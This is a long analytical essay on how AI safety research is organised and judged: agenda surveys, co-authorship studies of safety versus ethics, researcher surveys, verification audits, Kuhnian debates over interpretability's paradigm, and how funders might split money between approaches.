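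Adding the 500 people on product teams would nearly double the technical total and change the comparison with governance. On the original figures, the ratio of technical to non-technical staff fell from three to one in 2022 to six to five in 2025. With the product teams included, the 2025 ratio is about two to one. It is not obvious whether to include them, because the training that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a bomb also teaches it to follow instructions, which is what customers pay for.

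### Sorting a year of technical research

Arb Research's review covers the year ending 30 November 2025. The compilers gathered more than 3,000 links to papers and blog posts, kept roughly 800 and sorted them into about 70 research agendas. They grouped work into an agenda if it had similar methods, similar aims, or the same leaders and collaborators. They call the review shallow because they aren't specialists in most of its subjects and spent only about two hours on each entry. They left out policy, misuse and security.

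The number of works listed under each agenda gives a rough picture of what people published. A work listed under several agendas is counted once for each.

| Part of the review | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding and controlling behaviour from outside the model | 222 | 29% |
| Interpretability | 202 | 26% |
| Evaluations | 183 | 24% |
| Theory | 65 | 8% |
| Systems of many AIs or many people | 62 | 8% |
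| AI that supervises or explains AI | 25 | 3% |
| Safety by construction | 13 | 2% |

Work on behaviour, interpretability and evaluations, most of it experiments on existing models, makes up nearly four fifths of the entries. Red-teaming, which means attacking current models to see what they do, has 57 entries, nearly as many as all of theory. Theory's share is still larger than the 2% it had in the staff estimate. Neither figure measures effort well, since a theorist may spend a year on one proof. The compilers also admit that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", meaning work that can already be written up as a paper. Early theory often can't be, so the review probably undercounts it. The review also puts some theory, such as the theorems about debate, under other headings.

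#### Approach and target case

Arb Research also labelled agendas by approach and by target case, using a version of Ngo's axes. The engineering, behavioural and cognitive approaches correspond to his three kinds of research. The target case is the level of alignment difficulty an agenda is designed for. In the worst case, AI systems widely seek power and can deceive people without practice. In the optimistic case, a model's written reasoning is faithful and alignment is easier to achieve than dangerous abilities.

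The table below counts the labels of 21 agendas. All 21 agendas concern the behaviour or internal workings of models, so the table can't be used to compare experimenters with theorists.

| Approach | Average | Pessimistic | Worst | Varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Behavioural | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cognitive | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| More than one | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Eleven of the 21 aim at the average case, and eight of those are pure engineering. Only two, AI control and reverse engineering, aim at the worst case.

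These labels are rough. The review's *Methodology* page calls them a "best guess", and the compilers define optimistic, pessimistic and worst cases but not "average", the most common label in the table. They also changed what the axis measures, from how badly a system might behave to how hard alignment will be. Ngo put mechanistic interpretability in his pessimistic column, while the compilers put reverse engineering, which is much the same work, in the worst case. If reclassifying a single item can raise or lower the worst-case total by half, the table supports only the broad conclusion that engineers mostly aim at the average case.

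The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* also matches agendas to a list of problems from what it calls the "orthodox" view of the field. It links 24 agendas to the difficulty of specifying human values, and only six to the difficulty of keeping an AI open to correction and shutdown. These matches too are guesses about what an agenda would achieve if it succeeded.

#### Categories that change every year

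The review's main division changed from controlling versus understanding AI systems in 2024 to black-box versus white-box work in 2025. Black-box work treats a model as a sealed unit, while white-box work examines its internals. Evaluations had grown so much that the compilers gave them a top-level section. They also added sections on multi-agent work, training data and the written specifications that tell models how to behave, and they split and merged many agendas. They grouped agendas less by who led them and more by the kind of solution they offered. They describe the resulting classification as specific to 2025.

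Some changes between editions of a survey are accidental. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety 2024* at first left out a researcher who had been listed in the 2023 edition under "Social-instinct AGI". After he pointed this out, the compilers restored the section. Someone who compared the two editions before the correction might have concluded that work on his agenda had stopped.

The length of the list also can't be used to measure the field's growth. It went from about 200 links in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. The compilers think the field is growing by around 20% a year, which would have increased the list from 300 links to 360. Most of the other 440 were probably found through a more thorough search, which the compilers give as one of their two reasons for the increase.

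The compilers also tried to have an AI system rebuild the categories from the papers themselves, and report only that the results "weren't very good". This is slight evidence that the field doesn't consist of a few sharply separated groups, since the system might have found them if it did. But the compilers published no measure of how bad the results were, and the system may have been poor at the task. A clustering that appears to work can be just as uninformative. The common method k-means, for example, divides any collection of papers into as many groups as the user asks for.

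### Who writes with whom

Co-author networks can be used to look for groups of researchers without considering what their work is about, though naming the groups requires doing so. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used one to study the separation between AI safety and AI ethics. They began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to remove papers whose titles and abstracts weren't mainly about either subject. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

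Each paper received a score:

score = safety keywords matched / (safety keywords matched + ethics keywords matched)

Papers with a score of 1 are pure safety, those with a score of 0 are pure ethics, and those in between are mixed. There are 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and only 609 mixed papers. Each author also has a score, calculated in the same way from all their papers together.

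Roytburg and Miller then linked every pair of authors who had written a paper together, leaving out people with only one paper. Of these links, 83.1% joined people in the same group, a tendency called homophily. Of the links involving a safety researcher, 73.5% led to another safety researcher, and the equivalent figure for ethics researchers was 68.2%.

The real network had significantly more homophily than two kinds of randomised network, called null models, which were used to test whether chance could produce so much. A label shuffle keeps every link in place but assigns the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random. A rewiring keeps the number of links each author has but changes whom they are linked to.

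Their figures also allow an estimate of the chance level. Let *a* be the share of links within safety, *b* the share within ethics and *c* the share between them. Then

*a*/(*a* + *c*) = 0.735, *b*/(*b* + *c*) = 0.682 and *a* + *b* + *c* = 1.

The solution is *a* = 0.47, *b* = 0.36 and *c* = 0.17. Every link has two ends, and safety researchers are at about 55% of those ends. If people chose co-authors without regard to group, about 0.55² + 0.45², or 51%, of links would stay within a group. The actual share, *a* + *b*, is much higher at 83%.

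#### Homophily built into the method

Some of that gap comes from how Roytburg and Miller assigned the labels. When two people write a paper together, its keywords count towards both their scores, so co-authors tend to get similar labels whatever their other interests. A pure safety author can never be linked to a pure ethics author, because their joint paper would make at least one of them mixed.

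Yet about one link in six crosses between the groups, so Roytburg and Miller must have assigned at least some mixed authors to one group or the other. That conflicts with their description of the 83.1% as links between people "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". Mixed authors are 51% of everyone with two or more papers.

Shuffling the authors' labels doesn't correct the problem, because it also removes the similarity that comes from sharing a paper. A fairer test would shuffle the papers' labels and then recalculate each author's score. Co-authors would still resemble each other in the shuffled data, and any additional homophily in the real data would reflect whom people chose to work with.

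Half of the repeat authors used keywords from both lists, and this large mixed group is some evidence against a deep divide. But a single keyword from the other list is enough to make someone mixed. "Testing" and "validation" are on the safety list, so a fairness auditor who mentions validating her results has used a safety keyword. "AI governance" is on the ethics list and "AI arms race" is on the safety list, which would make a paper about governing an arms race mixed even if nobody in AI ethics was involved. In a trial on 225 papers sorted by hand, the safety keywords matched 41% of the papers they should have excluded, and the ethics keywords matched 56%. The language model later removed irrelevant papers, but the scores of the remaining papers still came from the keywords.

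#### Steps between authors

Roytburg and Miller also counted how many steps separate one author from another. A co-author is one step away, and a co-author's co-author is two. The table gives the share of author pairs connected within a given number of steps.

| Steps | Safety to safety | Ethics to ethics | Safety to ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
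| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected, against 21.5% in the shuffled networks. Roytburg and Miller conclude that something impedes collaboration between the fields. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers are connected within five steps, so part of the apparent gap between the fields comes from sparse connections among ethics researchers. At seven steps, the difference between cross-group pairs and the within-group average is no longer statistically significant. The separation is clearest at three steps, which is also the distance at which people are most likely to meet.

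The 21.5% may also be too high a standard. If a computer shuffled labels only among the pure safety and pure ethics authors, the expected figure would be the average over all pairs, which is about 18.6% for groups of these sizes. The higher figure suggests that the shuffle also included mixed authors. They probably have more papers and co-authors, because each extra paper is another chance to use a word from the other list. In that case, the real gap is closer to two percentage points than five.

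#### Bridges and missing papers

Roytburg and Miller also report that contact between safety and ethics depends on very few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two fields, and the best-connected 5% lie on 88.1%. But the figures are almost as high in networks with shuffled labels, at 52.9% and 86.4%. Well-connected people lie on most of the shortest paths between any two groups in this network, so their importance has little to do with safety and ethics. The paths through the top 1% vanish when Roytburg and Miller remove the 100 best-connected authors, but this also happens in both kinds of randomised network.

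The network excludes preprints because they haven't been peer reviewed and often appear later at a conference, which would count them twice. This is sensible, but it affects the two fields differently. Two conferences on the ethical and social side of AI, FAccT and AIES, supply 1,349 of the 6,442 papers. Safety researchers publish much of their work in blog posts and company reports, including most of the agent foundations research and many of the experiments described in earlier sections. The network therefore mainly includes safety researchers who publish at academic conferences, and they may be closer to ethics researchers than the rest of their field is, or further from them.

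The study still makes it likely that most people who publish on one set of topics write with others who do the same, but it can't show why. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) describe four ways safety and ethics researchers deal with each other: confrontation, disengagement, peaceful but separate coexistence, and attempts to connect the two fields. Any of the first three could leave the same gap in a co-authorship network. Roytburg and Miller suggest that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual, but they would have to ask the researchers to find out.

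### What researchers say about their methods

For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. They asked about human research, which collects data directly from people through experiments, surveys, interviews or fieldwork. For example, if the bank wants to know whether its hurried reviewers notice the loan agent's mistakes, someone has to study the reviewers, because testing the agent won't answer that.

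The sample included 32 technical researchers, 26 sociotechnical researchers, 25 who worked on governance and 10 who worked on normative questions such as ethics. In every discipline, people said they would value doing more human research than they did. They also rated how useful human and non-human methods would be for four risks, which differed in how serious and how close they were. Bo and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the difference between the two ratings. Leaving out governance, the model's estimates give

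preference for human methods = 0.74 − 0.32*T* − 0.38*L* − 0.33*F*,

where *T* is 1 for a technical researcher and 0 for a sociotechnical one, *L* is 1 if the risk is low, and *F* is 1 if it lies in the future.

For a serious present risk, technical researchers still prefer human methods by 0.42 points, compared with 0.74 for sociotechnical researchers. For a serious future risk, such as human extinction, these preferences shrink to 0.09 and 0.41. Technical researchers prefer non-human methods only when a risk is both low and distant. The two groups therefore differ in degree, and how distant a risk is matters about as much as a researcher's discipline.

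The disciplines didn't differ detectably in how serious they thought the four risks were. The only detectable difference was that governance researchers thought the risks were closer than the others did. This is surprising given the quarrels over extinction and bias, but the way Bo and colleagues recruited participants may explain it. Most came through a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which tries to bring the two communities together, and people hostile to the other side would be unlikely to attend. With about 30 people in each group, the survey may also have been too small to detect a moderate disagreement.

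Technical researchers reported working across disciplines significantly less than the other participants did, which is consistent with the co-authorship findings. Yet 77 of the 93 participants identified with more than one research area, which casts doubt on any method that gives each person one label.

#### Why people don't do the research they value

The interviews help explain the difference between what people value and what they publish. One researcher had fully planned a study of how people interact with AI, but it would have cost $300,000 and a major grant fell through. Another put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000. A doctoral student whose adviser cared mainly about benchmarks was trying to "shoehorn in" questions the student thought important while keeping the thesis looking like ordinary AI research. A woman in a theoretical group avoided human studies because she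 feared colleagues would dismiss them as women's work.

In the survey as a whole, lack of time was the biggest obstacle, with an average rating of 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4, followed by lack of money at 2.3. Worries about careers averaged only 0.93, so the student and the theorist may be unusual. But their stories are a reason not to infer researchers' beliefs from counts of papers. If experiments on models take less time and money than studies of people, researchers will publish more of them even if everyone agrees that both are needed.

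Bo and colleagues, all six of whom do human research, acknowledge that their interview volunteers probably already favoured it. They think the real division is stronger than the one they measured, because they reached too few sceptics. That would be true if the missing sceptics were mostly technical researchers, which is plausible, but the study's data can't confirm it.

Only about ten of the 111 experts in the survey described in the previous section were safety researchers. If their opinions varied by about one point on the five-point scale, their average would be uncertain by roughly 0.7 in either direction. That margin is smaller than the gap between them and other academics, but it doesn't account for views that members of one fellowship may share. The finding that most experts hardly knew the instrumental convergence thesis is more reliable because it rests on the whole sample.

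#### An ethnography of the safety community

Surveys also depend on people knowing and admitting why they believe things, whereas an ethnographer watches what they do. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) summarises an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues (2024) of the part of AI safety that grew out of effective altruism and longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority. Ahmed and colleagues observed its forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They found close personal networks, a shared jargon, a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a fairly small group with a lot of influence on policy. They warned that such a community could come to think too much alike.

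Their account suggests how a gap between communities could last without anyone wanting it. If people judge work partly by its author's reputation, someone who made their name at an ethics conference starts with a disadvantage. But other fields also have jargon and famous names, and a study of one community can't determine whether AI safety relies on them more than AI ethics does. The study also doesn't cover the many researchers at companies and universities who joined later and never used the forums.

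### Who checks the results?

A community that relies on trust needs outsiders to check its claims. In a pilot for a larger study, Navaie looked for signs of such checks in ten alignment papers. Four were about training models on human feedback, three about red-teaming and other safety tests, two about interpretability and one about robustness. He recorded which of five features each paper had.

| Feature | Papers | 95% confidence interval |
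|---|---|---|
| Discusses remaining risk or uncertainty | 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% |
| Reports worst-case or adversarial results | 4 of 10 | 17% to 69% |
| Meets the standard for openness | 1 of 10 | 2% to 40% |
| Meets the standard for complete reporting | 1 of 10 | 2% to 40% |
| Cites independent verification of its main claim | 0 of 10 | 0% to 28% |

All four papers with worst-case results were about safety testing or robustness, where such results are the goal. None of the papers on human feedback or interpretability had any. With so few papers this is only a hint, but Arb Research's review also labels most engineering agendas as aiming at the average case.

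Navaie gives most weight to the absence of independent verification, meaning a replication, an outside audit or a red-team study by someone else. When none of *n* papers has a feature, his interval for the share of papers that have it extends up to 3.84/(*n* + 3.84), or 28% for ten papers. He concludes that independent verification can't be common in alignment research.

His evidence supports a narrower conclusion, because he looked for verification in the papers themselves. Other people usually repeat an experiment after it is published, too late for the original paper to cite the replication. Betley and colleagues' original report of emergent misalignment, for instance, could not have cited Drake and Eberstadt's later repetition of the experiment, so the repetition wouldn't count in its favour by this measure. Navaie found that the researchers didn't arrange outside checks before publishing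 these ten papers. That finding still matters, because regulators in other safety-critical industries often insist on such checks.

He also scored eight influential papers 0, 1 or 2 on each principle of a code of research conduct that he proposes. He writes that independent verification scored near zero in all four areas of research, but in his table, the principle that covers it averages 0.75 for work on human feedback and 1 for both interpretability and robustness. The discrepancy may arise because that principle also covers reproducibility, so a paper could earn a point by releasing its code.

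Navaie coded the ten papers alone. A second person scored three of the eight papers in the audit and agreed with him on 83% of the scores, which is encouraging but based on only 24 judgments. Navaie also advocates the code he was testing, and he acknowledges most of these limits. The full study will have at least 30 papers and two coders. If it again finds no verification, the upper limit will fall to about 11%. To learn how often researchers check one another's work after publication, someone would also have to search the later literature for attempts to repeat each result.

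## Is AI safety divided into paradigms?

Researchers can check one another's results only if they agree on what counts as a check. Kuhn thought that a mature science gets this agreement from its paradigm, an achievement that a community uses as a model for its later work. If experimenters and theorists have different paradigms, some of their disagreements may be about standards that neither side has stated.

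Most people use "paradigm" more loosely than Kuhn did. Roytburg and Miller write of "the AI Safety paradigm", treating the whole field as one paradigm. *Safety without alignment* (2023) calls alignment the dominant paradigm for safety and also uses the word for the idea that AI should be subordinate to people. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) applies it to concept-based interpretability, which is only one part of interpretability research. A large paradigm can contain smaller ones, but each has to fit Kuhn's description separately.

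### Five tests

Kuhn's account suggests five signs of a paradigm: a model achievement, shared standards of good work, agreed puzzles, common training, and difficulty in judging rivals' results. Technical research and long-term research each include both experimenters and theorists, so neither can be a single paradigm if experimenters and theorists work in different ones. That leaves experiment, theory, governance, and near-term work, which score roughly as follows.

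| | Experiments on models | Alignment theory | AI governance | Fairness research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model achievement | Several small ones | For debate only | Doubtful | Yes |
| Shared standards | Partly | For proofs, not definitions | No | Partly |
| Agreed puzzles | Partly | Within small groups | Partly | Yes |
| Common training | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Difficulty judging rivals | Some | Some | Little evidence | Some |

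Fairness research has the strongest claim to a model achievement, ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, which gave auditors an example to follow and theorists a puzzle to solve. Some experimenters use emergent misalignment in a similar way, reusing Betley's data and questions, but oversight researchers work from other examples. A few theorists have built on the 2018 debate theorem, while those in agent foundations are still choosing their mathematical objects. Kuhn compared a paradigm to a judge's decision that later courts extend. In governance, New York and Illinois similarly followed California's SB 53 with laws like it, though legislators can copy a law before anyone knows whether it works.

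Standards vary even among experimenters. Navaie argues that safety researchers can't simply adopt mainstream machine learning's shared benchmarks, checklists and habits of releasing code, because they have to show what a system won't do, and benchmarks measure what it can do. They also need to limit the worst outcome, whereas benchmarks usually report an average. He thinks that if a model passes 99.9% of its tests, the 0.1% it failed are more informative than the rest. According to an essay on the Transformer Circuits Thread, which publishes Anthropic's interpretability research, familiar statistics are safer in mature fields, where people know their pitfalls. In a young field, they can hide the structure researchers are trying to find.

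Several groups have agreed on lists of problems. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), for example, brought together researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and several universities. But Kuhn compared scientific puzzles to crosswords, which a skilled solver can expect to finish, and nobody can expect to solve the problem of controlling a superintelligence. *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011) said that AI research as a whole had no paradigm and that, without agreed puzzles, researchers chose whatever questions their methods could address.

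Training is the weakest sign that AI safety is divided into paradigms. Adam Shimi, who studies how alignment researchers produce knowledge, contrasts their field with complexity theory, where a trained reader can place a new paper by the type of result it proves. Readers of alignment research, he says, often have to guess from the author's name. Interpretability has the beginnings of a common training, and one guide advises newcomers to spend at most a month on the basics before learning through projects of one to five days. This is similar to Kuhn's idea of learning from solved problems, but much shorter than a physicist's education.

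### How the same results lead to different conclusions

Experimenters and theorists usually agree on what an experiment found but disagree about how much they can infer from it about far more capable systems. This disagreement can divide them as much as a dispute over the findings would.

Suppose two researchers each give a new safety method a 20% chance of working on a superintelligence, and the method then passes a test on a current model. Both think a method that would work on a superintelligence has a 90% chance of passing. The experimenter gives a method that would fail on a superintelligence a 30% chance of passing today's test, while the theorist gives it 85%. By Bayes' rule, each should update as follows:

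new odds = old odds × P(pass if it would work) / P(pass if it would fail).

The experimenter and the theorist both start with odds of 1 to 4 in favor of the method. Each pass multiplies the experimenter's odds by 3 and the theorist's by about 1.06. After five independent passes, the experimenter is 98% confident in the method and the theorist is only 25% confident.

This is the best case for calling them rival paradigms. The experimenter thinks the theorist is stubborn, the theorist thinks the experimenter is naive, and five more papers of the same kind won't bring them together. Naming the disagreement would help, because they could then argue about the 30% and the 85%. Similarly, two researchers commenting on Google DeepMind's change of direction in interpretability used different standards of progress. One complained that much of the field had a "marginalist" mindset and no longer aspired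 to solve alignment. The other replied that most progress in the world comes from marginal improvements, and that many people think such improvements can substantially reduce the risk.

But "paradigm" may be too strong a word, because the two researchers in this calculation use the same rule and differ over one number, which could take any value between theirs. Someone who set it at 60%, for example, would end up 65% confident.

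Researchers also combine methods and accept results from the other side. Theorists changed the rules of debate because of Beth Barnes's experiments with human debaters. Hubinger shares the theorists' worry about a first failure but tests his ideas on models. MIRI moved from technical research to policy, and Irving left the large companies and later co-founded an organisation that does theory. These moves would be harder if the researchers worked in separate paradigms.

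Labels can also deepen the separation between research groups. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found that interpretability researchers use "mechanistic" in four ways, to mean research that makes causal claims, any study of a model's internals, one particular community, or the whole field of interpretability. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), the mechanistic community published much of its early work on blogs and forums, and academics who interpreted language models were mostly unaware of it. The academics later complained that the community overlooked established research, while its members thought their own explanations gave deeper insight. The split began with where people published, so the name can't be its only cause. But once the name existed, people could treat similar work outside the group as part of another field.

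### The dispute over "pre-paradigmatic"

In 2020, Christopher Olah's team at OpenAI wrote in *Zoom In* that Kuhn's description of pre-paradigmatic fields felt "eerily reminiscent" of interpretability. Researchers didn't agree on what to study, which methods to use or how to evaluate results. Some wanted benchmarks, while others wanted to test explanations on users. Olah's team proposed studying a neural network as biologists study an organism, by making falsifiable claims about its parts. They traced a small circuit that detects curves in images, in which earlier neurons tuned to a similar angle excite a curve detector and those tuned to the opposite angle inhibit it. Anyone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what will happen when they edit the connections between these neurons.

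Many people now call alignment as a whole pre-paradigmatic, but they disagree about what follows. John Wentworth thinks researchers in a pre-paradigmatic field must put a lot of effort into explaining their assumptions, because readers don't share them. Thomas Kwa, another alignment researcher, thinks this misreads Kuhn. On his reading, a paradigm wins by solving problems that its rivals already recognise as acute, not by researchers explaining their outlooks until everyone agrees on an average. Kwa would ask people in several camps which problems matter to them, then work on those problems with his own methods.

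His advice suits problems such as test awareness, which troubles experimenters, theorists and regulators. It is less useful for controlling a superintelligence, which many theorists consider the most acute problem, because nobody can yet demonstrate a solution that the other camps would have to accept.

Shimi warns against settling on one framework too early, which could happen in two ways. Researchers might make agency the subject of the whole field, hoping that a complete theory of it would make alignment easy. But a field's first paradigm often turns out to be unsuited to the questions that later scientists think fundamental, and replacing it can take decades. Researchers might also fix the meanings of "AI" and "well-behaved" now and make everyone work within those definitions, which could lead to steady progress on the wrong problem. Shimi would let several paradigms coexist. One critic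 doubted that anyone was urging the field to settle early, and Shimi replied that people had done so in private. Even without such urging, a large company or funder can make one method dominant by hiring for it.

Another view is that the field should aim to become good at creating paradigms, finding where they fail and replacing them. Researchers would then worry less about which stage they had reached and more about how well they judged each other's work. A sceptic feared that any formal ranking of research would lead people to chase the ranking and follow the crowd. Someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years also can't count on having time to replace paradigms several times.

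Wentworth considers it extremely obvious that the paradigm will change before superintelligence arrives, and he doesn't expect progress on today's smaller problems to carry over by default. Many current safety methods assume that AIs run on neural networks or reason in human language, and he doubts that either will be true of far more advanced minds. He also doesn't think people can leave alignment research to AIs. To trust them, people would first have to detect work that looks right but isn't, and ensure that any successors the AIs build stay aligned. He thinks these are already the hard parts of alignment.

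Wentworth's opponent in that exchange replied that most productive research is on small problems, even in fields that once needed a new paradigm. The opponent also argued that developers could choose to reach superhuman AI by scaling up machine learning, so that existing safety tools still applied, and that careful use of current methods might bring the risk of handing over to superintelligence down to about 25%. Wentworth accepted that someone could try this, but thought it very unlikely that anyone would. So they disagree partly about what developers will choose to build, which a theory of scientific change can't settle.

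### Safety as engineering

Kuhn wrote mostly about people trying to explain nature. Kwa objects that AI safety aims instead to produce a particular artefact, a superintelligence that is good for humanity. Physicists with different paradigms may disagree about what counts as an explanation, but Kwa thinks safety researchers mostly agree about ends and are confused about means. One reader of Shimi's essay *My Number 1 Epistemology Book Recommendation* similarly thinks the field has paid too much attention to pre-paradigmatic science and too little to complex engineering such as the Apollo programme. Engineers can use several methods on one machine without having to decide which paradigm is true.

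Kuhn's account may not fit all of science either. A commenter quoted in *Highlights From The Comments On Kuhn* (2019) calls his examples atypical and says molecular biology works too differently from fundamental physics for one theory to cover both. Kwa expects AI agents to be more like biology, with complicated mechanisms and few elegant laws.

The comparison with Apollo has its own weakness, because its engineers could measure a rocket's thrust and already knew the laws of motion, whereas nobody can yet measure alignment that way. Shimi's essay recommends Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature*, a history of people in a similar position. To compare early thermometers, they needed something that always happened at the same temperature, such as water boiling. But they couldn't tell whether it did without a reliable thermometer, and water's boiling point turned out to vary. They started with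 rough fixed points anyway and improved them as their instruments improved. Hubinger's model organisms, with their known flaws, could give alignment researchers similar rough fixed points.

Kwa's claim about shared goals is more accurate for alignment researchers alone than for alignment researchers and fairness auditors together, since the two groups often want to prevent different harms. He thinks Kuhn's ideas apply better to interpretability than to alignment as a whole, because interpretability researchers already have models to study.

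### Interpretability under five descriptions

Sharkey (2025) argues in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* that interpretability inherited a paradigm from neuroscience and earlier neural network research. That paradigm includes the idea that networks represent things across many neurons, and the method of switching off parts of a network to see what changes. He identifies two "waves" within this paradigm.

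From about 2012 to 2021, researchers looked for meaning in individual neurons. They then found that some neurons respond to unrelated things, which was an anomaly for this approach. Olah's team, for instance, found a neuron that detected cars by looking for windows above wheels, but the next layer spread the car signal over neurons that mostly detected dogs. They proposed superposition as the explanation, meaning that a network can represent more features than it has neurons. From 2022, researchers used sparse autoencoders to separate these features again, but new anomalies followed. For example, nobody could say exactly what a feature was, and a larger autoencoder often split one feature into several. Sharkey thinks a crisis began in 2025.

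His own candidate for resolving it, parameter decomposition, divides the network's weights instead of its activity:

*θ* = *θ*₁ + *θ*₂ + … + *θ*ₖ,

where *θ* is all the weights and each *θ*ᵢ should carry out one mechanism. The parts have to add up to the original network, so in theory the method can't leave a mechanism out or keep splitting one indefinitely. One commenter replied that much of the same argument would work for activity, and asked why decomposing weights was so different. Sharkey answered that he hadn't called it a new paradigm, or even a new wave.

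Kuhn's stages fit this history well until the end. Kuhn held that scientists keep a failing paradigm until they have a better one, but the teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic gave complete explanation less priority without having a replacement. Sharkey also concedes that whether interpretability has a paradigm is subjective, since it looks pre-paradigmatic when viewed as a branch of machine learning. *Mech Interp Lacks Good Paradigms* points out that the field's standard methods would fail to explain even a microprocessor, which engineers understand completely. So researchers may have a paradigm and still need a better one. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) takes the middle position that many researchers now share principles, problems and methods but still have to resolve disputes about method.

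A funder who accepted Kuhn's description would mostly back the leading approach during normal science and support challengers once anomalies accumulated.

In Lakatos's terms, the hard core of the ambitious interpretability programme is that networks contain meaningful parts that people can identify. Researchers protected this assumption by studying combinations of neurons instead of single neurons, and then by repairing faults in the autoencoders used to find them. Some of this work was progressive, because the components let people predict how steering would change a model. But the prediction that interpretable classifiers would work better on unfamiliar data mostly failed. By Lakatos's standard, a funder should ask for new predictions and count how many come true, but should not cut off a programme after a few bad years. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability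 Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI has held talks about acquiring or working with Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, who helped develop the study of circuits. This interest is evidence of demand for the research, but it does not count as a successful prediction.

Laudan's description of research as lasting traditions fits the change of aims best, because a tradition can give up even its central assumptions. Google DeepMind's team says that its new approach is broader than mechanistic interpretability, though the researchers use the same skills and tools. Laudan would also count the missing definition of a feature as a problem worth solving, even if solving it didn't improve any test score. A funder who agreed with him that rival traditions last would support more than one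 for many years and compare how many problems each had solved.

Research teams could divide the labour, with some looking for complete explanations and others building tools for current models. Nanda told Wiblin that the most ambitious vision is probably dead, but his team still wants some people to do basic research. Under this arrangement, a funder would pay for both kinds of work and look for gaps between them. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* includes the objection that the two kinds of work don't really coexist. If funders and employers judge everyone by performance on practical tasks, the projects that score well will survive, whether or not they add to understanding. Dividing the labour therefore requires separate standards for each kind of work and continued funding for both.

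Describing AI safety as a loose set of agendas, as Arb Research's list does, requires the fewest assumptions. This description fits the field's blogs, start-ups and change of aims, but it doesn't explain why sparse autoencoders disappointed people or what should come next. A funder who relied on it would judge each project separately and could easily miss that several depended on the same assumption.

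No single description is best on every point. Kuhn's best explains the anomalies, and Laudan's best explains the change of aims. The objection to a division of labour identifies a danger that a funder can address.

### Backing one approach or several

Suppose approach A has a 20% chance of solving a problem with $10 million in funding and a 25% chance with $20 million. Approach B is less promising, with a 10% chance if it gets $10 million. Whether a funder with $20 million should split the money depends on how the two approaches are related.

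| Relation between A and B | Chance with $10 million each | Chance with $20 million for A |
|---|---|---|
| At most one can succeed | 30% | 25% |
| They succeed or fail independently | 28% | 25% |
| B succeeds only if A does | 20% | 25% |
| The solution needs both | 2% | 0% |

The last row assumes that A and B succeed independently and that B achieves nothing without money. In the other rows, B is worth funding if the chance that A fails and B succeeds is more than the 5 percentage points A would gain from the extra money.

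Rival paradigms or programmes belong in the first row if their basic assumptions exclude each other, and a strict division of labour belongs in the last. Traditions and agendas could fall in any row. Ten teams that all rely on sparse autoencoders are close to the third row, even if their projects look different, because one mistaken assumption could make them all fail. A commenter on the Google DeepMind announcement complained that a single approach had dominated interpretability for years and that its failure was foreseeable. On Wentworth's view, most current alignment work has the same weakness, because it assumes that advanced AI will resemble today's neural networks. Even a modest chance that he is right is a reason to fund some research that doesn't share that assumption.

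This is a reason for the field as a whole to pursue several approaches, provided they would fail for different reasons. That doesn't mean every funder should split its money. If each team needs $15 million to achieve anything, dividing $20 million equally between two teams wastes all of it. A small funder may do better to support one approach that others neglect, which also adds variety to the field.
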